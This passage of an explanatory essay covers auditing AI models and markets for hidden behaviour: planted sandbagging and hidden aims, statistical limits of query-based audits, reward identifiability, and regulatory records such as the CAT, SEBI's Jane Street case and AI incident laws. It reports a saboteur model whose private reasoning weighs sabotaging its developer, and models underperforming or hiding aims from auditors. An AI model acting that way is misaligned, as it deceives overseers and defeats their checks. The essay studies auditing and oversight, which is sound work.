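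But crude planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that crude planting often damages a model's general abilities. They retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method. The *logit lens*, a tool for examining a model's internals, tended to improve more at revealing the hidden rule in models whose general abilities recovered more. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain why Pando found no reliable benefit from the logit lens.

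Experiments with planted sandbagging could also make detection look either easier or harder than it would be for sandbagging that a model developed by itself. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that developed the strategy by itself might have to work out when to use it, and its written reasoning could reveal the strategy. It might also adapt to resist an auditor, which the models in the experiment couldn't do.

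Natural behaviours also pose a problem for tools that need an earlier version of the model without the behaviour. When Shenoy and colleagues built their add-on using a model that already had the behaviour, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10% for two behaviours. An aim that emerged during a frontier model's main training might be present in every version available to the auditor.

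AuditBench addresses the realism problem by varying how its models are trained, since nobody knows which method produces models most like a future frontier model. This lets researchers discard tools that work on only one kind of planted model, but it can't show that the remaining tools would work on an aim that nobody planted.

### Auditors who know what to look for

People playing an auditing game know that something may be hidden, and often what kind of thing it is. For example, Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor that the model knew the user's gender, so the auditor only had to choose between two answers. A monitor watching a commercial model has no such hint, and most of the oddities it finds will be harmless.

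Lamerton and Roger measured how much hints help auditors, using models that secretly favoured a particular person under narrow conditions. Auditors limited to a fixed set of query techniques detected nothing until they knew whom the model favoured. Even then, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that most existing detectors need to know which behaviour to look for. Its own method doesn't need to know this, but it requires a clean reference model and access to activations.

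The games are less artificial for companies that audit a model before release, because those companies do look for hidden aims. Treutlein and colleagues used a lighter version of Anthropic's real procedure for that reason. An outside monitor can also get hints from the public. Sheshadri and colleagues found it much easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. A complaint that a model treats one company's employees differently would give an auditor something specific to test, even through ordinary chat.

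### From habits to aims through an API

An auditor may uncover many of a model's behaviours and still miss the aim behind them. Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to a copy of the model from the 2025 game. Across 100 questions, the model described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the add-on and two without it. But none of its answers stated its aim, which was to get high scores from reward models. An API user would have to find such behaviours without the add-on and then work out what they had in common.

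As with the lamp shop's discount, the auditor needs a situation in which the possible aims lead to different behaviour. A model might recommend bottled water because it learned a fixed habit, or because it is trying to score well with a reward model that favours such advice. An auditor could tell the model about an invented bias in reward models and see whether it starts to exploit that bias. A fixed habit wouldn't produce that change. But a model that recognised the test could hide its aim by behaving normally, and one that simply followed instructions might exploit the bias because it took the description as a request.

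Some of the clearest evidence of intent in these experiments came from models' private reasoning. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, a saboteur model refused an unauthorised request. In its reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether refusing would give it more freedom to do so later. An outsider who saw only the reply would have counted the refusal in the model's favour. Users of OpenAI's API would be in that position because the API encrypts its models' reasoning.

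An API audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has one, and uses a method that would find it 22% of the time, the average for AuditBench's hardest models. Even if the method never raised false alarms, finding nothing would lower the estimate only to about 8%.

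## Mathematical limits on what traces and queries can show

An audit that finds nothing wrong still gives a numerical result, because it rules out misbehaviour above a certain rate. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of conversations, it behaves well in one random conversation with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent queries all miss the behaviour is therefore

$$(1-p)^n$$

For a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of conversations, an auditor who sends 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of seeing nothing.

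### Behaviour too rare to sample

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, which means *n* clean queries rule out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

After a thousand clean queries, the true rate could therefore still be 0.3%, or three million cases in a billion conversations. An auditor needs about three million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour even once. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

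The same arithmetic applies to developers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI replays earlier users' conversations with a new model and examines its replies. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit after release found none. The 3/*n* rule gives that threshold for 100,000 conversations. A behaviour just below it could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. A sample of that size has about a 10% chance of catching it.

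The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour every time it occurs. If a grading program detects only half of the cases, *n* clean results rule out only rates above 6/*n*. Estimating a rate takes far more data than seeing one case. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases found, so an error of 10% requires about 100 cases. If the behaviour occurs once in a million queries, finding 100 cases takes about 100 million queries.

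### Ways to use fewer queries

A query that a model usually refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, and forecast how the highest probability in a set of queries grows as the set gets larger. In their model, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of that highest probability by the same fraction. Suppose the fraction is a half. If the most dangerous of 100 queries gets a harmful answer once in 100 million tries, the most dangerous of 1,000 will get one once in 10,000 tries, the most dangerous of 10,000 once in 100, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in ten.

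When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But each forecast relies on the ten highest values in the test set and on the assumption that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. In most of the experiments, the researchers also read the probability of particular words directly from the model. An outsider whose API doesn't supply those probabilities would have to send each query many times to estimate them.

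Auditors can also focus on the inputs most likely to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this with school maths problems, by learning which versions of a problem a model tends to get wrong and sampling those more often. The auditor then has to correct for the oversampling. If a type of problem makes up 1% of the original set and 50% of the sample, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The method estimated error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 10,000 failures for that precision, which means testing 100 million problems if the error rate is 0.01%.

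*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates in stages how often a model produces a rare output, such as an extremely long reply. The researchers draw random prompts, keep those with the longest replies, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If they keep the top tenth three times, and a fifth of the final set passes the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. They needed as few as 200 queries. They built the prompts from another model's vocabulary, so the estimates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't show how often real users would get such replies.

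This method works only for behaviour that comes in degrees. A slightly long reply suggests where to look for a longer one. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular password, there is no such clue, because a prompt with half the password gets a normal reply.

### Behaviour that depends on context

The 3/*n* rule applies only to the kind of queries the auditor sent. Suppose a model gives bad legal advice whenever a user mentions a certain law firm, which happens in one conversation in 10,000. An auditor who replayed a million random conversations would see the problem about 100 times. Another auditor might send a million exam-style questions, none of which mentions the firm, and conclude that the rate is below three in a million, when the rate in ordinary use is about 33 times that limit. An auditor who suspected that mentioning the firm caused the problem could find it with a single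 query.

Queries can also fail to be independent. In 2025, a fault repeatedly sent some users' Claude requests to the wrong servers. During that fault, a thousand requests from one account would have been much weaker evidence than one request from each of a thousand accounts.

Outsiders rarely have a random sample of real conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had newer OpenAI models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. For three recent models, the rates were on average within a factor of about three of those in OpenAI's private data.

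That is surprisingly close for conversations two or three years out of date. But for six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat is mostly short chats and contains little of the long, tool-based work in which agents fail, so a larger sample of the same chats would not fix this.

### Different aims, same behaviour

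The owner of the lamp shop could have had several aims that led to the same prices. The same problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to work back from an agent's behaviour to the reward it is pursuing, where a reward is a number attached to each outcome. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Ng and Russell that gives the exact set of rewards consistent with an agent's behaviour. A reward *R* fits if

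$$(P_\pi-P_a)\,V\ge 0\ \text{ for every action } a,\qquad V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$$

*V* lists the total future reward the agent can expect from each situation, with later rewards discounted by γ. *P<sub>π</sub>* gives the probabilities of moving from one situation to another if the agent behaves as observed, *P<sub>a</sub>* gives them if it takes action *a* instead, and *I* is the identity matrix. The condition means that no other action would have given the agent a higher expected future reward.

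Many different rewards always fit the observed behaviour. If every outcome is worth the same, no choice is better than any other, so any behaviour fits. Doubling every reward, or adding ten points to each, also leaves the best choices unchanged. Amin and Singh regard rescaled rewards as the same aim in different units, like dollars and cents. The more serious problem is that two different aims can lead to the same action in every situation the observer has seen.

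Take an invented support assistant that has two actions, advising a customer to repair an appliance or to replace it. It has always advised repair, and in every recorded case repair was both cheaper for the customer and more profitable for the company. Suppose its reward is

$$\text{customer's saving} + r \times \text{company's profit}$$

where *r* is the weight on profit. If *r* is 0, the assistant cares only about the customer, and if *r* is 100, it cares almost entirely about the company. Both values fit the record.

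The observer needs cases in which the two interests conflict:

| Customer's saving from repair | Company's loss from repair | Assistant's advice | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £10 | Repair | *r* is at most 2 |
| £20 | £20 | Replace | *r* is at least 1 |
| £30 | £20 | Repair | *r* is at most 1.5 |

After the first test, each further test halves the remaining range, so ten more would narrow it to about a thousandth of its width. Amin and Singh prove a general version of this result. If the observer can choose how actions lead to outcomes, a few experiments are enough to recover the reward, apart from its units. But no experiment can rule out a constant reward, since an agent indifferent to everything could behave in any way.

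The proof assumes that the agent always makes the best choice for its reward and that the observer knows what each action leads to. A language model's replies vary randomly, and the model may not be pursuing any consistent reward. The example also depends on the observer's guess that only the customer's saving and the company's profit mattered. If the assistant favoured repair to keep waste out of landfill, the tests would have produced a misleading value of *r*, or answers that no value of *r* could explain.

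Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) criticises earlier methods for returning a single, possibly overconfident answer. It estimates how plausible each of many rewards is, and narrows the set of plausible rewards as it gets more evidence. *Learning from Failures* (2025) finds that giving more weight to failures reduces the number of rewards that fit the evidence.

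An auditor doesn't always need to settle on one aim. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given use. As long as repair suits both the customer and the company, the value of *r* makes no practical difference. It starts to matter when prices change or the company gives the assistant a new job.

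### What black-box queries can establish

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can achieve with queries alone. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, though not always enough. Their main reason is that queries test the finished system. An auditor who sees only the training data or the training procedure can't be sure how the system will behave, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave very differently. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part.

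An audit can be treated as a hypothesis test of whether a system meets a stated requirement. Some requirements concern averages, such as a rule that a hiring program must select men and women at similar rates. An auditor who submits 1,000 random applications from each group can estimate the gap with a standard error of about two percentage points. Other requirements concern the worst case, such as a rule that a model must never give instructions for making a weapon. An auditor can prove a violation of such a rule by finding one bad reply, but can't practically collect enough good replies to prove compliance.

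An auditor's conclusion also depends on what the auditor presumes at the start. Suppose the rule is that a model may give a harmful reply to at most one query in 1,000, and 3,000 random queries produce none. An auditor who presumed that the model complies can say only that the test didn't show a violation, while one who presumed that it doesn't comply can reject that presumption at the usual 5% level.

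Cen and Alur apply this point to New York City's Local Law 144, under which auditors must test hiring software for bias using enough data to be "statistically significant". The rules don't state the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the software is fair, and it is fair, more data can't produce a statistically significant confirmation of fairness. An employer presumed to comply also has good reason to release as little data as possible, whereas one presumed not to comply has to provide evidence that it does.

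Casper and colleagues argue that queries are too limited for rigorous audits. Their main objection is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> different prompts just 20 tokens long. The auditor has to guess which prompts matter, and the results depend on those guesses. With access to the weights, an auditor can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, or train the model further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The 2025 auditing game offers some support, since the one team limited to an API failed to find the hidden aim.

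In an earlier draft, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur replied that wider access allows deeper audits, but that companies also have trade secrets and private data to protect. They thought black-box access was "often sufficient". They agree with Casper and colleagues that it has blind spots, including the developer's intentions, which much of American law considers when assigning blame.

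Newer experiments suggest that the value of seeing inside a model depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors for three auditing tasks and varied how much of the audited model each detector could see. For estimating how differently a small model treated two groups, more queries and a larger detector usually helped more than seeing inside the model. This makes sense because that difference is a property of the model's outputs.

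In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector given only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however much data it had, because either answer is plausible for any query unless the auditor already knows how the model would respond. Detection improved when the detector was also given the model's internal values, which contain information about the input that produced them.

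The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors without access to the models' activations scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 training examples. Detectors given one layer of activations scored 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000.

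These figures probably understate what queries can do. In the training data, a reply counted as a lie if a model that had been told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. An auditor could ask the question again in a neutral setting and compare the answers, but the detectors received only one reply at a time. Internal access was also much less useful for unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds.

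All these limits apply even if the audited party treats the auditor like any other user. A party that can recognise the auditor can treat it differently. This weakens active probes more than passive observation, because passive records come from the system's dealings with other users.

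## Records that only law or agreement can provide

Records of ordinary use are harder to stage than replies to an auditor, but most are private. Financial regulators can demand them by law, and since late 2025 researchers in the European Union have had a legal route to some platforms' internal data. Arrangements for AI are newer and cover much less.

### A record of every order

The SEC proposed a single record of US stock and options orders in May 2010, 20 days after the Flash Crash. Fourteen years later, in July 2024, the exchanges reported that the system, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), was fully working, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

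Exchanges and brokers must report where each order began, every firm it passed through, and any change, cancellation or trade. An order may have one identifier at a broker and another at an exchange, so the CAT's operator links the identifiers and gives the whole chain a single code. A separate code identifies the customer, so an investigator can follow one customer across brokers and markets. Hasbrouck and Saar had to guess at such links from the timing and size of orders.

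An older system, the "electronic blue sheets", holds only completed trades, so it can't reveal spoofing by someone who cancels nearly every order. The CAT can reveal such spoofing, but it doesn't cover futures, so Sarao's E-mini orders would not have appeared in it.

Only the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulatory body, can search the CAT. Since January 2026, the CAT has not had to collect customers' names, addresses or years of birth, so an investigator who finds a suspicious customer code has to ask the broker who the customer is.

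In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was $248 million, partly because the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times the volume in the original plan. In March 2026 the SEC agreed to let the operators save money by deleting data more than three years old (regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026)). That could matter in slow cases like Sarao's, where the American complaint came five years after the trades it described.

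Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking direct control of the CAT and asking Congress to fund it. Brokers would still report much the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

The proposal would also require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, or within one second for clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)). Two firms' clocks could therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds. Fast traders react within a few milliseconds, so even a complete record may not show which of two firms acted first.

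### The case against Jane Street

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), used account-level records to reconstruct the trading of Jane Street, an American firm. SEBI became interested in the firm in April 2024, after press reports of a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret strategy for Indian options. In July 2025 SEBI issued an interim order accusing the firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. India's National Stock Exchange included the full order in a circular, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

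The alleged scheme depends on options. A *call* on the index gains value when the index rises, and a *put* gains value when it falls. Trading in these options far exceeds trading in the shares. On 17 January 2024, when that week's options expired, turnover in Bank Nifty options was equivalent to 353 times the turnover in the 12 shares. Someone who could move the share prices a little might therefore make much more on the options than on the shares.

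SEBI looked for suspicious days as follows:

1. Treat four companies as one trader, because company filings showed common ownership and their trading accounts used the janestreet.com domain.
2. Rank the days from January 2023 to March 2025 by the group's profit on Bank Nifty options, and take the top 30.
3. Keep the 19 on which options expired, examine the trading minute by minute, and narrow these to 17. Add one day from an earlier review.
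4. Study the most profitable day, 17 January 2024, in detail, then look for the same pattern on the others.

| Time on 17 January 2024 | Bank shares and their futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:46 a.m. | Bought ₹43.7 billion | Built a bet on a fall, equivalent to ₹321 billion |
| 11:49 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | Sold nearly all of it | Closed part of the bet and let the rest expire |

If the index fell by 1%, the firm would lose about ₹0.4 billion on the shares and futures and gain about ₹3.2 billion on the options. It made ₹7.35 billion on Bank Nifty options that day. SEBI found the same pattern on 15 of the 18 days, and a different one, aimed at the closing price, on the other three. SEBI started from the most profitable days, so its method can't show how often the firm traded the same way and made little or nothing.

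SEBI measured Jane Street's effect on prices by taking the difference between each trade's price and the previous trade's, then adding up the differences. In ICICI Bank's shares that morning, the differences added up to +₹1,652.85 for Jane Street's purchases and −₹1,659.30 for everyone else's trades, while the share price fell from ₹994.20 to ₹987.75. The ₹1,652.85 can't be the amount by which Jane Street held up the price, because the share would then have fallen below zero without its purchases.

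Such totals build up even when the price has no net change. Suppose the bid is ₹100 and the ask is ₹100.05. If an eager buyer and an eager seller take turns to trade, a thousand times each, the buyer's total is about +₹50 and the seller's about −₹50. The figures do show that Jane Street was buying aggressively while others sold. Its share of the market is more informative. It accounted for roughly 15–25% of all buying in most of the bank shares while it was active.

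A trader can also have an innocent reason to buy shares and bet against the index at the same time. According to Risk.net's *More than arb*, the index opened that day more than 500 points higher in the options market than in the shares. An *arbitrageur* would buy the cheap shares and sell the expensive index, and in the order book this would look like the morning SEBI describes. But the two sides of an arbitrage should be about equal, and Jane Street's options position was 7.3 times as large as its holding of shares and futures. Risk.net's source says the firm was running other strategies in parallel. If so, most of the options position may have been a separate bet that bank shares would fall. The trades fit both this account and SEBI's, so the dispute is about what Jane Street intended.

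Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that shares in the index had risen when the firm was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also argues that earlier reviews by SEBI and the exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). It deposited the ₹48.4 billion that SEBI called unlawful gains, and SEBI lifted its ban on the firm's trading in July 2025, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India.

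The appeal is now a dispute over access to records. Jane Street wants the order logs, with times, prices, quantities and the names of the traders on the other side. SEBI replied that the firm had enough material and should explain its trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). SEBI says the other traders' names are irrelevant because it does not allege that Jane Street colluded with them. On 21 October 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the request (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). No court has ruled on whether the strategy was manipulation.

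Outsiders with only public prices could not have got this far. TradingHub, a surveillance-software vendor, tried to reconstruct Jane Street's trading on 8 May 2025 and concluded that the firm had lost money, but SEBI's order showed a small gain. TradingHub's *An Analysis of SEBI's Jane Street Order (Part 1)* attributes the error to a gap between share and futures prices that the vendor's futures chart did not show.

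Even SEBI's records contain only what the firm did. Kansal (2025), in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*, suggests that trading firms might have to keep dated versions of their code and a log of what triggered each strategy. A log that recorded an arbitrage signal before the morning's purchases would give Jane Street's account support that order records can't provide.

### Researchers' rights on platforms

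The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders two kinds of access to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can ask for data that is already public on the site, such as posts and their view counts, in a form they can analyse. Vetted researchers can also request internal data. The detailed rules for vetting took effect on 29 October 2025:

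1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, explaining which risk to society the project concerns, who is funding it, and how the data will stay secure.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets.
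4. The researcher analyses the data, sometimes only inside a secure system, and must publish the results free of charge.

A request could cover the data behind personalised recommendations or the results of a platform's own experiments. For example, Solarova and colleagues had only 28 paid ads to use in judging whether TikTok profiled minors. A vetted researcher could ask for the data TikTok used to choose those ads. The law limits this access to research on systemic risks in the EU, so a journalist with a general suspicion about a feed would not qualify.

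The European Commission has enforced the rule on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers and for two other breaches, which concerned its paid checkmarks and its archive of ads. X's terms had forbidden even eligible researchers to scrape public data, and its application process created further barriers. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court early in 2026. The Commission had also preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome.

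### What AI developers must report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations carries this risk. Developers must test these models, including adversarially, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching them. The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code.

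A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. The companies that have signed it include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of their model's involvement, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

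California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

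These laws concern severe harm. The bugs that made Claude worse in 2025 probably would not have counted as incidents, nor would quietly replacing one model with another. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a government website and hurt nobody might not fit either category.

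The reports also depend on the developer noticing the incident. A market regulator with the CAT can search everyone's orders for patterns that no trader disclosed, but California's office receives only what a developer has found and judged reportable. The law exempts those reports from public-records requests. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in a review up to 54 days after it happened, so a 72-hour reporting limit that started at discovery would still have meant a late warning.

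Developers publish a good deal voluntarily. A new model usually comes with a *system card*, which describes its abilities, risks and test results. Government institutes such as AISI also test some models before release, by agreement with developers. Much of what outsiders know about the agent incidents of 2026 comes from the companies' own reports. But a company can stop publishing, or leave out a result, without outsiders knowing.

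### Permission to test

Outsiders who gather independent evidence may break the provider's terms. OpenAI's terms of use have forbidden attempts to discover its models' underlying components or to bypass its safeguards and rate limits. Sending ordinary prompts and comparing the replies seems to comply with these terms. Inferring a model's design from response times, as Gu and colleagues did, might break them on a strict reading. Researchers who test whether safeguards work also risk breaking them, because they have to try to bypass the safeguards.

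In the United States, the criminal risk to researchers has fallen. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the computer-crime law in court, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that using test accounts in breach of a website's terms would not in itself violate that law. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers commit to not suing over good-faith research that follows rules for reporting flaws, and to protecting qualifying researchers from losing their accounts. Some vetting is needed because anyone caught asking for weapon instructions could otherwise claim to be doing research. Universities or other independent bodies would help decide who qualifies, because developers might favour friendly researchers if they decided alone.

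### Names for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers that would let people see which AI system they are dealing with and find information about it, such as past incidents. Websites can already verify some agents through digital signatures. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy the agent's browser name but can't produce the signature without the secret key. OpenAI introduced such signatures for its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

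A valid signature identifies the operator, but not necessarily the model. Signatures also can't identify agents that don't sign their requests, and the agents that reached the German wiki through Tor probably would not have signed theirs. Signatures could still help indirectly, because if most legitimate agents used them, a site could limit what unsigned programs may do.

A permanent identifier could also let websites track the person an agent works for. A possible compromise, modeled on the CAT's customer codes, is to show the site only a code and have the operator reveal whose it is when an investigator has a legal reason to ask. To connect visits across several sites, an investigator would need those sites to keep the same code in their logs.

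### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan for US legislation includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. Evaluators with the right access could examine internal models and read reasoning that the API encrypts. They could also check whether the model the company tested is the one it serves, which an outsider can't do for a closed model.

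David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies such as Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than new rivals can. That is a reason to exempt small developers, as SB 53 does from many of its duties, but it doesn't show that inspection would fail. A more practical worry is that evaluators who depend on a laboratory for access, or hope to work there, may become reluctant to criticise it.

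The best argument for wider access is that in 2026 every identification of the model behind an incident came from the organisation running it. But the CAT's history shows that a comprehensive record can be expensive and can also put private information at risk. The American Securities Association, a trade group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Randall (2026) reports in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* that the association renewed its demand to remove retail investors' identifiers from the CAT after a leak of case files at the SEC. A leak from a central store of chatbot conversations would be much worse, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles.

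Most questions about a model's identity or changes can be answered without reading users' conversations, though. A dated log of the weights, system prompt and routing rules a company used would contain nothing about its users. But the log would include trade secrets, and details of the safeguards could help attackers, so a company would have good reason to show it only to a regulator or vetted evaluator. Investigating a harmful agent is harder, because the evidence is in records of the agent's activity, which often include someone's private data.

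The table compares the main records. For the CAT, the timing column gives the proposed rule.

| Record | Timestamp | Who acted | Completeness | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ order feed | Milliseconds in the 2007–08 samples | Not shown | Visible orders and all executions on one exchange | Anyone who buys it |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Most firms' clocks within 50 milliseconds | Broker, plus a code for the customer | US share and options orders, not futures | SEC, exchanges and FINRA |
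| Indian exchange records used by SEBI | At least to the second | Account holder | Orders and trades on the exchange | SEBI and the exchange; the accused firm in part |
| Public platform data under the Digital Services Act | Time of each post | Account name | Only what the site shows publicly | Eligible researchers |
| Internal platform data under the Act | Depends on the request | Usually a code or group totals | What the regulator approves | Vetted researchers |
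| Replies from an AI model's API | Time of creation | Model name, which the user can't verify | The user's own requests | That user |
| Server logs of websites that agents visit | Time of each visit | Network address; a signature from some agents | One site | The site's owner |
| AI incident reports | Dates of the incident or its discovery | Developer | Only what the developer notices and must report | The authority that receives them; the public sees little |
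| AI developers' internal logs | Set by the developer | Account and model version, if the developer records them | Potentially all use, for as long as the developer keeps it | The developer, and authorities with legal powers |
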